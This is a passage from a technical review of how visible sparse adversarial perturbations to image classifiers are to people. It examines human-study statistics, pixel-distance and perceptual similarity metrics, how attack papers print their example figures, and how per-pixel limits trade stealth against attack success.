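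The tolerance is debatable. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of untouched pictures varied. In the most variable experiment it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92, so they set the tolerance at 0.2. That figure reflects the variation they could expect from the choice of participants, and a gap of that size could still matter to an inspector.

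The same reasoning applies to studies that don't use a rating scale. *Pushing the Frontier* concludes that M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 are equally perceptible because participants picked 30% of the M-Attack pictures and 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures. Only ten people took part, and their individual results varied by about 8 to 10 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a true difference of ten points.

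The experiment by Guo and colleagues was much larger, with a median of 1,638 trials per participant, so its score of 51% is stronger evidence than a near-chance score from a small study would be. Even so, 51% could reflect a slight ability to see the change. In 10,000 independent trials, for example, the standard error would be half a percentage point, so a score of 51% would be weak evidence that people could see something. Researchers who want to call a change invisible should decide before the experiment how far above 50% the score can be.

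An attack can pass an equivalence test even if some of its altered pictures are easy to detect, because the test compares averages. Suppose untouched pictures have an average rating of 0.9 and altered ones get the same ratings, except for one in 20 that everyone rates −2. The gap is only 0.145, so the attack would pass as imperceptible in a large enough study. Sparse attacks could easily produce this pattern, since the visibility of an altered pixel depends so much on its background. Reporting the hit rate for each picture would reveal such failures.

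## What pixel distances and similarity scores miss

Experiments with observers are slow and expensive, so most papers on attacks instead report a number computed from the original and changed images. The simplest such measures are the distances from the first section and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which comes from image compression. Suppose that in a plain mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, either 50 pixels turn white, so that each of their colour values moves by 0.5, or every colour value moves by 8/255.

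| Measure | 50 pixels turn white | Every value moves by 8/255 | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 50 | 50,176 | Sparse |
| L1 | 75 | 4,722 | Sparse |
| L2 | 6.1 | 12.2 | Sparse |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.031 | Dense |
| PSNR | 36 dB | 30 dB | Sparse |

For a picture with N colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the PSNR in decibels is

10·log₁₀(N / L2²).

For pictures of a given size, PSNR is just the L2 distance on another scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the L2 distance adds 6 dB.

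The sparse change is 63 times smaller than the dense one by L1 and 16 times larger by L-infinity. Someone sitting at a desk would easily see the white pixels. The dense change could take many forms with the same five numbers. If all the values rise together, the picture becomes slightly lighter, and nobody could tell without the original. If they rise and fall at random, the grey turns grainy.

All five measures depend only on how much each value changes. They don't depend on whether the 50 white pixels are scattered or form a block, or on what surrounds each changed pixel. Erasing a white speck from a grey wall gives the same distances as adding one, so the distances can't be used to tell damage from repair.

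### Near, but not alike

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small distance between two pictures is neither sufficient nor necessary for them to look alike. In their view, two pictures can be a small distance apart and look different, or a large distance apart and look alike.

To show that it isn't necessary, they point to two 32 by 32 pictures, of a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had shifted and rotated slightly. The changed pictures still look much like the originals, but in each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ. The L2 distance is at least 15.8, which is larger than the distance for the dense change in the table, even though that change was made to a picture with 49 times as many pixels.

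Sharif and colleagues ran three user studies, with 399 people in total, to show that nearness isn't sufficient. Each person saw 25 small pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw pictures that an attack had altered to fool a classifier. A third saw pictures that were about as far from the originals but had been altered to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

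| Distance | Pictures | Size of the change | Untouched | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 75 handwritten digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 study used the attack by Papernot and colleagues. A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. People were confident in their wrong answers, at 4.19 on a five-point scale.

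These are generous limits. An L2 distance of 6, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves every colour value by about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues chose this limit because they found no established one, and they accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. The L0 result also doesn't apply to the pixel budgets that current attacks use on ImageNet. Editing 4.48% of a 224 by 224 photograph would change about 2,250 pixels, which is enough to redraw part of an object, whereas 50 pixels are rarely enough.

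The studies measured recognition rather than detection, so the 97% for attacked digits doesn't show that the changes were invisible. That choice makes the main result stronger, though, because keeping changes within these limits didn't guarantee that people would even name the object correctly.

### SSIM and the effect of averaging

Similarity scores are supposed to do better because they use the picture as well as the perturbation. SSIM, which Sen and colleagues included in their comparison, works in two steps. As Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2020), in *DeepFL-IQA*, describe it, the score first uses brightness, contrast and structure to build a map of local similarity, then takes the average of the map. The usual formula for each small window is

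[(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the two versions of the window, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances and σ₁₂ the covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂ are 0.0001 and 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they prevent division by zero. Two identical windows score 1.

A single white pixel on flat mid-grey raises the variance in a 7 by 7 pixel window from 0 to 0.005 and lowers that window's score to 0.15. However, only 49 of the picture's 50,176 windows contain that pixel, so the average score barely changes. The next table gives the same calculation for other changes, ignoring the edges of the picture.

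| Change to a flat mid-grey picture | PSNR | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns white | 53 dB | 0.999 |
| 50 isolated pixels turn white | 36 dB | 0.96 |
| A block of 5 by 10 pixels turns white | 36 dB | 0.997 |
| Every pixel becomes 8 levels lighter | 30 dB | 0.998 |
| Every pixel becomes 8 levels lighter or darker at random | 30 dB | 0.48 |

SSIM separates the two dense changes, which no pixel distance can do. It does much worse with the sparse changes. Gathering the 50 pixels into a block raises the score from 0.96 to 0.997 because fewer windows contain a white pixel, but a white rectangle on a grey wall is about as noticeable as scattered dots.

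The score also reflects masking to some extent. If the window contains texture with a standard deviation of 36 levels, changing a pixel of average brightness by half the range lowers the local score only to 0.89, compared with 0.15 on the flat background.

Sharif and colleagues found similar failures in ordinary pictures. Slightly rotating the horse lowered SSIM to 0.36, but swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig left it at 0.95. Adding random noise to the picture of the actors lowered the score more than the swap did, to 0.87, even though noise doesn't change who is in the picture.

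### Scores from inside a neural network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes the two pictures. At each layer, the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each one. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple version with three steps:

1. Scale the list at every position to length 1.
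2. For each layer, average the squared difference between the two pictures' lists over all positions.
3. Add up the layers and take the square root.

The original version also weights the numbers to fit human judgements.

The averaging in step 2 dilutes an isolated pixel in the early layers. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer AlexNet as the network for LPIPS. Its first layer covers the picture with overlapping patches of 11 by 11 pixels, spaced four pixels apart, so one pixel falls within at most nine of the 3,025 patches. Each position in later layers covers a larger part of the picture, so the same pixel can influence many more positions, by amounts that depend on the network.

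Step 1 has the opposite effect. In a flat area the network's responses are often weak, so a stray pixel can completely change the direction of a list of responses, which then counts as much as any other list. LPIPS may therefore react strongly to a white dot on a plain wall, as it should, but no simple rule gives the size of that reaction. If the network inside LPIPS shares the attacked network's weaknesses, the score may also rise because the attack worked, as the Inception V3 feature distances did in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

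DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) also uses a network's responses, along with the picture's colour channels. It calculates the mean and variance of each channel or response map over the whole picture, plus the covariance between the two versions of that map. It puts these into fractions like those in SSIM, then combines the results with weights fitted to human ratings. The design makes the score tolerant of changes that people don't care about, such as replacing one patch of grass with another.

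DISTS compares whole pictures at once, which makes a few changed pixels very hard to detect in the colour channels. If 50 pixels of average brightness move by half the range in a photograph with a standard deviation of 57 levels, the structure fraction for the colour channels falls only to about 0.998, where 1 is the best value. The network's maps may change more, but DISTS also summarises each of them over the whole picture.

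### Ratings of salt-and-pepper noise

Image-quality researchers have long studied impulse noise, or "salt and pepper" noise, which sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum. It closely resembles a full-range sparse perturbation. Two large collections of rated pictures include it. One is TID2013, which has 3,000 pictures made by applying 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to 25 originals, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021). *A survey on IQA* (2021) reports that 971 observers took part in the ratings.

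The other is KADID-10k, which Lin and colleagues built from 81 photographs and 25 kinds of distortion. Crowd workers saw each distorted picture beside the original and rated the difference from "imperceptible" (5) to "very annoying" (1). Each picture received 30 ratings. *DistortBench* (2026) lists the strengths of impulse noise as 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the noise affects whole pixels, the mildest strength changes 0.1% of them, the same share as in the 50-pixel example, which is 197 pixels in KADID's larger pictures (512 by 384). If it affects individual colour values instead, 0.1% is about 590 values, which could be spread over nearly as many pixels.

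Lin and colleagues set the distortion strengths by hand on a few pictures, aiming for ratings from bad to excellent. This suggests they expected the mildest noise to bother few people, even next to the original. That is some evidence that 0.1% of stray pixels may not look obviously ugly, but the rating range was a target for all 25 distortions, not a measurement of how people rated this one.

*A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (Varga, 2019) tested 29 scores against these ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if a score orders the pictures as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On impulse noise, SSIM's correlation was 0.880, and nearly all the others were between 0.80 and 0.91.

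That result is only limited support for using SSIM on sparse attacks. The noise in KADID-10k covers a thirtyfold range of densities, so counting the altered pixels would probably order the pictures quite well too. Researchers studying attacks usually need to compare pictures with the same pixel budget, and Varga's results for each strength give a rough idea of how much harder that is. Across all 25 distortions, SSIM's correlation was 0.718, but it was 0.565 among pictures at the mildest strength and 0.436 among those at the strongest.

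The scores did worse on distortions confined to small areas. For solid coloured blocks at random places, SSIM's correlation was 0.588 and no score had a correlation above 0.6. For small patches copied to nearby positions, SSIM's correlation was only 0.426. A narrow spread of ratings could explain part of this, since it is hard for any score to correctly order pictures that people find about equally bad.

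GMSD, which takes the standard deviation of its similarity map instead of the average, did slightly worse than SSIM on impulse noise (0.858), coloured blocks (0.568) and patches (0.409). The standard deviation should be more sensitive to local damage, since it should rise when one spot is badly damaged and most of the picture is intact. However, GMSD also builds its map differently from SSIM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the average.

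In TID2008, the forerunner of TID2013, PSNR did well on impulse noise. *Color image quality assessment measure using multivariate generalized Gaussian distribution* (2014) reports a correlation of 0.872 for PSNR and 0.687 for a form of SSIM. *Full-reference image quality assessment by combining global and local distortion measures* (2014) also found that PSNR beat most other scores on impulse noise and several other kinds of noise. SSIM may do worse because one stray pixel in a flat window drops its local score almost to the minimum, so further pixels add little. More elaborate scores aren't always better for stray pixels, and SSIM's result on one collection of pictures doesn't predict its result on another.

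### What the LPIPS study tested

Laidlaw and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that LPIPS works for adversarial examples. They showed people on Mechanical Turk an ImageNet photograph and an altered version of it in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. People then said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the pictures were identical, people said "different" 4.1% of the time.

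The altered pictures came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two attacks limited L2 or L-infinity distance, and two limited LPIPS distance. The other three altered the data of compressed JPEG files, shifted pixels slightly or changed colours. For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better than L2 with people's judgements.

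None of the seven attacks was sparse. All of them can spread their changes widely, which suits LPIPS because it averages over positions. The correlation also uses averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could match those averages well and still be wrong about single pictures. That matters more for sparse attacks, because their visibility depends heavily on the background.

Even among these attacks, changes made under the same LPIPS limit weren't equally visible. With a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the image pairs from one LPIPS attack different, but 27% of those from the other. Part of that gap could be because an attack doesn't always reach its limit.

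Adding a sparse attack to the same experiment might not settle the question either, because the views are so short and a blank screen separates them. People could miss changes that they would easily find with more time, and LPIPS would then seem to overrate those changes.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Another approach is to keep pixel distances but choose a better exponent. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested exponents from 1 to 2, mostly in steps of 0.05, on nine classifiers and four sets of pictures. For each combination, they made the attack just strong enough to cut the classifier's accuracy to a third, then measured the shape of the perturbation.

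They consider L0 too strict a measure of sparsity because it counts tiny changes that nobody would see. One of their two alternatives, the Hoyer measure, is

(√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1),

where N is the number of colour values. It is 0 if all values change by the same amount and 1 if only one changes. The other, the Gini index, is better known as a measure of income inequality. The 50 white pixels have a Hoyer value of 0.97, while the dense change has a value of 0. But the value would still be 0.97 if the same 50 pixels moved by only 8/255, so the measure describes how concentrated a perturbation is and not how strong it is.

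Duhme and colleagues measure smoothness by blurring the perturbation and calculating how much it changes. Blurring hardly affects a gradual shift in brightness but almost erases an isolated dot. A third smoothness measure is based on how well the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels predict each value. These measures come closer to what the eye responds to, because a stray pixel stands out by differing from its neighbours. They are still calculated from the perturbation alone, so adding a speck to an image and erasing one give the same result.

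Smoothness levelled off at an exponent of about 1.4, while sparsity peaked near 1.3 instead of at 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this peak mainly to a switch of attack algorithm, because the one they used for higher exponents doesn't work at exactly 1. They recommend exponents between 1.3 and 1.5.

The study had no observers, so its recommendation concerns the shape of perturbations, not their visibility. It doesn't conflict with the exponent of 3 that best fitted the thresholds Sen and colleagues measured, because 3 is outside the range the study tested. The study also confirms that limiting L1 doesn't ensure sparsity, since attacks with exponents near 1 had to change almost the whole image to fool classifiers with adversarial training.

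### In defence of distances

Any replacement for pixel distances would struggle to match their convenience. Anyone with the two pictures can quickly compute the L0 or L2 distance and get the same answer. An LPIPS value is hard to interpret without knowing which network produced it, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that AlexNet tends to give values about twice as high as ResNet-50. In one version of their training method, the classifier being trained also computes the LPIPS distance, so the measure of similarity changes during training.

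A distance can also define a threat without any claim about vision. "The attacker may change 50 pixels" is a clear rule, and it suits the kind of test Cinà and colleagues have in mind, where visibility doesn't matter. Duhme and colleagues similarly say they value consistent attack strength over good-looking pictures, because it lets them compare models and norms.

This defence holds for conclusions about the classifier and, when the changes are very small, can extend to conclusions about visibility. When Laidlaw and colleagues limited the L-infinity distance to 2/255, people called 7% of the pairs different, not far above the 4.1% for identical pairs. A full-range sparse attack has no such limit, so the argument about visibility doesn't apply to it.

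Pixel distance fails when researchers use a limit on it to define which changes people would overlook. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against L-infinity attacks. It kept 55.7% accuracy against them at a strength where people called 11% of pairs different. When the attack shifted pixels slightly instead, accuracy fell to 4.6%, although people noticed only 17% of the changes.

It is also a mistake for a paper to present a lower L0 distance as greater stealth. Suppose one attack turns 50 pixels of a grey wall white, and another changes 100 scattered pixels by 8 levels each. The first has half the L0 distance, but anyone at a desk could find its pixels, while each of the second's changes is below the estimated threshold for seeing a single changed pixel.

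## Side-by-side pictures as evidence

Much of the argument about visibility is based on pictures. Authors print a photograph beside an altered copy and say in the caption or the text whether anyone could see the change. Two well-known papers on sparse attacks do this and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### Two papers, two verdicts

The first figure in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper shows an original photograph, with a box around an area to zoom in on, and three altered versions. The pixel counts in the table are based on an assumed image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

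| Rule for the changed pixels | Share changed | Pixels changed | Croce and Hein's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 0.04% | 20 | "Clearly visible" |
| The same magnitude cap everywhere | 2.7% | 1,355 | "Clearly visible" |
| A limit that depends on the surroundings | 2.7% | 1,355 | "Imperceivable" |

All three versions start from the same photograph, and two of them change the same share of its pixels. Any difference between those two must come from which pixels changed and by how much. If the verdicts are right, the figure also shows that changing fewer pixels doesn't always make a change harder to see, since a change to 20 pixels is visible while a change to 1,355 is not.

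In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard arrange altered ImageNet photographs in columns by how many pixels changed. They call the sparsest changes "either imperceptible or negligible" and find that the noise becomes more visible as more pixels change. But "negligible" implies that some of the sparsest changes are visible, because a viewer has to see a speck before deciding to ignore it.

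The papers also disagree about magnitude caps. *SparseFool* presents a cap as a way to make changes less visible and includes photographs capped at 10 levels. Croce and Hein used a cap of about 13 levels in their ImageNet comparisons and could still see some of the changes, because the colours didn't match the neighbouring pixels or the background was plain. Both caps are close to the 13 levels estimated earlier for a single pixel on mid-grey at a desk, so whether a change is visible could easily depend on the photograph and the viewer.

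Neither paper describes a test with observers. The verdicts come from the authors and fit what each team wanted to show. Croce and Hein were introducing an attack that hides its changes, so it helped them if other sparse attacks left visible specks. The *SparseFool* team was introducing an attack that changes few pixels. Both teams may still have described their pictures accurately.

In his 2022 thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas writes that perceptibility is subjective and can be arbitrary. Yet in the caption to three altered copies of a photograph, one with a sparse perturbation, he describes every copy as "hardly distinguishable by a human observer".

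Research on unrestricted attacks has also relied on authors' judgements. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) reports that few papers on these attacks backed their claims of imperceptibility with human experiments, and that none of those experiments gave statistically significant results. In *SCOOTER*'s later human experiments, people easily recognised the altered pictures.

### From the image file to the page

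Readers of a paper rarely see the exact pixels that the classifier received. An author may shrink a picture to fit the page, and software may compress it.

A common way to halve a picture's width and height is to replace each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. If one pixel in the block is white and the other three are mid-grey, the white pixel's difference from mid-grey shrinks from 128 levels to 32. Halving the picture again shrinks it to 8. The next table compares this method with other ways of resizing a picture that contains 50 such white pixels, none close together.

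| Treatment | Altered pixels in the result | Deviation from mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 128 levels |
| Halved by averaging | 50 | 32 levels |
| Halved twice by averaging | 50 | 8 levels |
| Halved by dropping every second row and column | 12 or 13 on average | 128 levels |
| Doubled by repeating each pixel | 200, in blocks of four | 128 levels |

The printed size also affects whether averaging makes a dot harder to see. If the author prints the smaller picture at half the width, the dot is as large as before but has only a quarter of its deviation, so it is much fainter. If the author stretches the picture back to its old width, the dot covers four times the area. At a desk, this dot would be about 2.8′ wide and would still just fit within the eye's widest summation zone, so by Ricco's law the larger area would roughly make up for the weaker contrast.

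JPEG compression also affects lone pixels. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A single odd pixel is described by small amounts of almost every pattern, and rounding reduces many of those amounts to zero.

JPEG compression with the standard's example settings, which many programs call quality 50, reduces a white pixel near the middle of a flat mid-grey block from 127 levels above the grey to about 57, and adds faint ripples to the rest of the block. A pixel that differs from the grey by only 8 levels disappears. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness. A magenta pixel, which differs from mid-grey mostly in hue, can lose about three quarters of its colour difference as a result.

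Resizing or compressing an adversarial picture for a figure may also stop it from fooling the classifier. The figure then shows a picture that is no longer a successful attack.

Even when the image file is unaltered, what readers see depends on its displayed size and their distance from it. If a 224-pixel picture is 2 cm wide on paper and the reader holds it 40 cm away, each pixel spans about 0.8 arcminutes. If another reader views the same page on a screen at that distance and enlarges it four times, each pixel spans about 3 arcminutes. These two readers could honestly disagree about whether the change is visible.

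### Crops, circles and difference maps

Authors often help readers find the changes. In their ImageNet figures, for example, Croce and Hein put an enlarged crop and a map of the changed pixels beside each altered photograph.

An enlarged crop makes altered pixels easier to notice. Enlarging a sixteenth of the photograph to the size of the whole gives each altered pixel 16 times its former area and leaves the reader only a sixteenth of the scene to search. A circle around a changed pixel removes the need to search. If a reader sees a change only with such help, someone looking at the plain photograph might well miss it.

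When authors claim that a change is invisible, an enlarged crop is a stricter test than the whole photograph, because a change that readers can't find in the crop is probably even harder to find at normal size. Croce and Hein point readers to the zoomed images as support for their least visible attack. However, each crop covers only the area that they chose.

Difference maps show only the perturbation, often amplified. The examples at the start of the paper by Shirian and colleagues show perturbations at 16 times their real strength and, according to the caption, "do not represent their original-scale appearance". Another of their figures uses a factor of 8.

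Amplification makes weak changes look strong and can hide how much stronger other changes are. In a map where black means no change and white is the maximum, multiplying the changes by 16 turns every change of 16 levels or more pure white. In one comparison, Shirian and colleagues matched ImageNet perturbations by their total L1 change. The median largest change was about 4 levels with a magnitude cap and 117 without one. The amplified map would show these as 64 and 255, so a 29-fold difference would look fourfold.

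Some maps stretch each perturbation separately to fill the whole range, as Croce and Hein's do for CIFAR-10. Changes capped at 0.1 can then look as strong as changes from black to white. Such a map shows where the changes are but can't be used to compare their strength between attacks.

Researchers who study image quality use similar aids on purpose. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) amplified differences, enlarged pictures and made altered copies flicker against a comparison image. They illustrate the first two aids with a photograph of a flower compressed to about 1/47 of its size. The damage is barely visible in the plain version but obvious once enlarged and amplified.

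Men and colleagues wanted observers to rank small differences reliably, and they accepted that the aids would exaggerate those differences. They measured distortion in units of the difference that half of all observers would notice. A distortion of 1.5 units in a plain comparison might measure as much as 3 with an aid, so they developed a way to convert the results back to the plain scale.

*Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes a similar approach, proposed for the JPEG committee's AIC-3 project. Some comparisons show the pictures at twice their normal size, with doubled differences and a flicker of 10 changes per second. Others show the pictures without these changes, and the final quality scale has to match the results from those comparisons. Attack papers could likewise use marked figures to locate a change and plain ones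 to judge whether people would notice it.

### Which examples reach the page

A figure has room for only a few photographs, and authors rarely choose them at random. An appendix figure in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows ImageNet pictures on which GRS succeeded and two rival attacks failed. Such pictures are uncommon. With 50 pixels, there were between 6 and 50 photographs out of 1,000, depending on the model, on which GRS succeeded and three older attacks all failed. The pictures in the figure illustrate the attack's strength well but may not look like typical results.

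The columns in *SparseFool* cover several levels of sparsity, which is better than showing only the sparsest results, but readers can't tell how many photographs belong at each level. On the network used for that figure, half of the successful attacks changed more than 0.23% of the pixels, or about 115 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. A column of very sparse examples could therefore represent a small minority.

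Selecting examples can make a figure misleading even when no one is dishonest. Suppose people would notice the change in 90% of 1,000 altered photographs. That would still leave 100 in which they would miss it, and a figure needs only about four. Shirian and colleagues chose their examples after fixing all their numerical settings, which kept the examples from influencing the results but did not ensure that they were typical.

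Failed attacks can also bias a selection of pictures, because they leave no adversarial example to print. If an attack fails mostly on smooth photographs, where changes are easiest to see, its changes will seem harder to see in the printed successes than they would in a random set. In some of their comparisons on small pictures, Croce and Hein mark each failure with a grey square.

The authors are also unusual viewers because they know which pixels changed and have probably studied the same photograph many times. They may notice a speck that others would miss, or be so used to it that it no longer bothers them. Readers know from the caption what to expect, so they may search longer for a change described as "clearly visible" than for one described as "imperceivable".

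Figures also lack hidden controls. They usually include the original image but label it, so readers don't have to judge whether it has been altered. Figures therefore can't be used to measure readers' false-alarm rate, which is how often they mistake an unaltered image for an altered one.

### What a picture can establish

One clear example is enough to show that some sparse changes are visible. If readers can point to the altered pixels in a plain version of Croce and Hein's first example, then changing 0.04% of a photograph doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. Readers can check their answers against a map of the changed pixels. It doesn't matter that Croce and Hein selected the example, because the claim is only that visible sparse changes exist.

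A side-by-side picture isn't enough to show that people can't see a change. A reader who sees nothing may have looked in the wrong place, viewed the picture at too small a size or seen a compressed copy, and another reader might find the change at once. So even the claim that the change in one photograph is invisible needs a test with several observers.

No set of examples can prove that sparse changes are generally invisible. If a viewer sees no change in ten altered photographs drawn at random, that viewer might still notice the change in up to 26% of the photographs that the ten came from, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 random photographs with no visible change, and the result would hold only for that viewer, that attack and those viewing conditions. The calculation doesn't apply if the authors selected the photographs rather than drawing them at random.

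### What a figure should report

Readers can judge a figure much better if they also have the exact images that the classifier received, at native resolution and in a lossless format such as PNG. The version in the paper can be smaller, as long as the caption gives the resizing method and the location of the originals. Croce and Hein already keep further examples in an online repository, where they could also store these files.

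Authors should draw the examples at random from all successful attacks and report how many attacks succeeded and how many failed. They can also add a striking case, labelled as one they selected. If they mix in one or two unaltered photographs and put the answers elsewhere in the paper, readers can check how often they mistake an unaltered photograph for an altered one.

The caption of a side-by-side picture should give the number of changed pixels and how much their values changed. *SparseFool* gives the number or percentage of changed pixels with many of its examples, and authors could add the median and largest change. The caption should also state the picture's intended width and viewing distance.

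Each altered photograph should appear twice, first unmarked and then with the changed pixels circled. The caption of any difference map should give the amplification factor. This invented caption shows how little space such details take: "These six photographs were drawn at random from 870 successes in 1,000 attempts. Each is 224 by 224 pixels, and the PNG files are online. Each attack changed 50 pixels; the median change was 140 levels and the largest was 231. The pictures are meant to be viewed at 5.6 cm wide from 60 cm. Circled copies and untouched controls are on the next page."

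## Making sparse changes less visible, and when an attacker needs to

The photograph whose changes Croce and Hein called "imperceivable" came from an attack that had to obey an extra limit on every pixel it changed. Such limits leave an attack fewer options, so it must change more pixels or fail on more pictures. The size of this effect varies a lot. Some limits have almost no effect, but most of those are too loose to hide the changes.

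### One cap for the whole picture

The simplest limit is a single cap on how much each colour value in the picture can change. *SparseFool* tested a series of caps, up to the full range of 255 levels, on 100 ImageNet photographs. The attack fooled a ResNet-101 on every photograph at every cap. With caps above about 25 levels, the number of changed pixels hardly varied.

Two later papers give exact figures. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports results for SparseFool and its own attack, GreedyFool, on ImageNet pictures at three caps. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the SAIF attack on Inception V3 at the same caps, but counts colour values instead of pixels.

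| Cap, in levels | SparseFool, median pixels | GreedyFool, median pixels | SAIF, colour values needed to fool about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 (no cap) | 80.5 | 27 | 50 |
| 100 | 94 | 41 | 100 |
| 10 | 615 | 222.5 | 1,000 |

With a cap of 100 levels, SparseFool changes 17% more pixels than with no cap, and GreedyFool changes 52% more. When the cap is lowered from 100 levels to 10, SparseFool changes 6.5 times as many pixels and GreedyFool 5.4 times as many. At the tightest cap, GreedyFool changes 552 pixels on average, more than twice its median, so some pictures need far more changes than the median.

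Caps that require few extra pixels do little to hide the changes. A change of 100 levels is well above every threshold in the earlier sections. A change of 25 is between the 13 levels estimated for a single pixel on mid-grey at a desk and the 31 at which the median participant of Sen and colleagues noticed 96 scattered pixels on the panda. Only the cap of 10 is below both, and at that cap the attack needs several times as many pixels.

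GreedyFool's pixel count still grew more slowly than the cap shrank. With a cap of 100 levels, 41 pixels can change by a total of 4,100 levels per channel, while with a cap of 10, 222.5 pixels can change by a total of only 2,225. One likely reason is that the gradient predicts small changes better than large ones, so an attack with a tighter cap makes fewer wasted changes. SAIF, by contrast, needed ten times as many values when the cap became ten times tighter.

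Croce and Hein object that uniform caps don't depend on the image's content. Almost any variation is easy to spot in a clear sky, so the cap has to be very small to hide changes there. The same cap then applies to gravel and leaves, where a larger change would go unnoticed.

### A limit that follows the surroundings

Croce and Hein give each pixel its own limit instead. They wanted to keep changes out of flat areas and away from horizontal and vertical edges, and to make pixels lighter or darker without shifting their hue much. For channel j of pixel i, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculate

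σᵢⱼ = √min(hᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ),

where h is the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and v is the standard deviation of the pixel and the neighbours above and below it. The new value must then have the form

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)·xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ.

The number κ sets how loose the limit is. The attack uses a single λ for all three channels of a pixel, so they rise or fall together.

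The table shows this calculation for one channel in three invented settings, with κ = 0.4, the value Croce and Hein used to test defences on CIFAR-10.

| | Perfectly flat sky (blue) | Slightly noisy sky (blue) | Grass (green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 220 | 220 | 120 |
| Left and right neighbours | 220, 220 | 219, 221 | 90, 150 |
| Neighbours above and below | 220, 220 | 219, 221 | 110, 160 |
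| Smaller standard deviation | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.085 |
| σ | 0 | 0.057 | 0.29 |
| Largest change allowed | 0 levels | 5 levels | 14 levels |

The attack can't change the pixel in the perfectly flat sky. A trace of camera noise allows a change of 5 levels, because the square root enlarges small numbers. The grass varies about 26 times as much as the noisy sky but allows a change less than three times as large, partly because of the square root and partly because the grass pixel is darker.

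Taking the smaller of the two standard deviations protects horizontal and vertical edges. A pixel on the vertical edge of a door frame differs from its left or right neighbour but matches the ones above and below, so σ is zero. Diagonal edges are not protected, because the picture varies in both directions there.

The formula also doesn't match human vision in dark areas. It limits each change to a fraction of the pixel's own value, so a black pixel can't change at all, even though viewers are relatively bad at seeing changes there. A white pixel between black ones could darken by as much as 70 levels, far more than the usual caps allow.

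Croce and Hein put the success rate of such attacks at 50 to 70% on standard models. On CIFAR-10, their gradient-based attack could change up to 100 pixels within the local limit, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.4% to 27.6%. The classifier therefore misclassified about 69% of the images it had originally got right. A version of CornerSearch with the same limits succeeded on about 41% of them. Without the local limit, CornerSearch succeeded on about 97% with only 10 pixels.

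The gradient-based version succeeded more often, but Croce and Hein found its changes easier to see at the same κ. It always used its entire pixel budget, and they suspect it sometimes moved neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Lowering κ to 0.25 made the changes less visible and the attack less successful.

For ImageNet, Croce and Hein printed examples made under the local limit. Dong and colleagues ran Croce and Hein's gradient-based attack with and without that limit and recorded the share of pictures on which the attack fooled the classifier.

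| Pixels allowed | Without the local limit | With the local limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 78.8% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 92.6% | 61.9% |

With the local limit, the attack needed 200 pixels to match the success rate it had with 50 pixels and no limit. Adding a cap of 10 levels on top of the local limit reduced the success rate at 200 pixels to 13.8%.

These figures are from 2020, and GreedyFool already outperformed the attack they describe. With a cap of 10 but no local limit, GreedyFool fooled the classifier on 47.2% of pictures by changing 200 pixels. The gap between the two columns is more informative than either column, though a stronger attack might narrow it.

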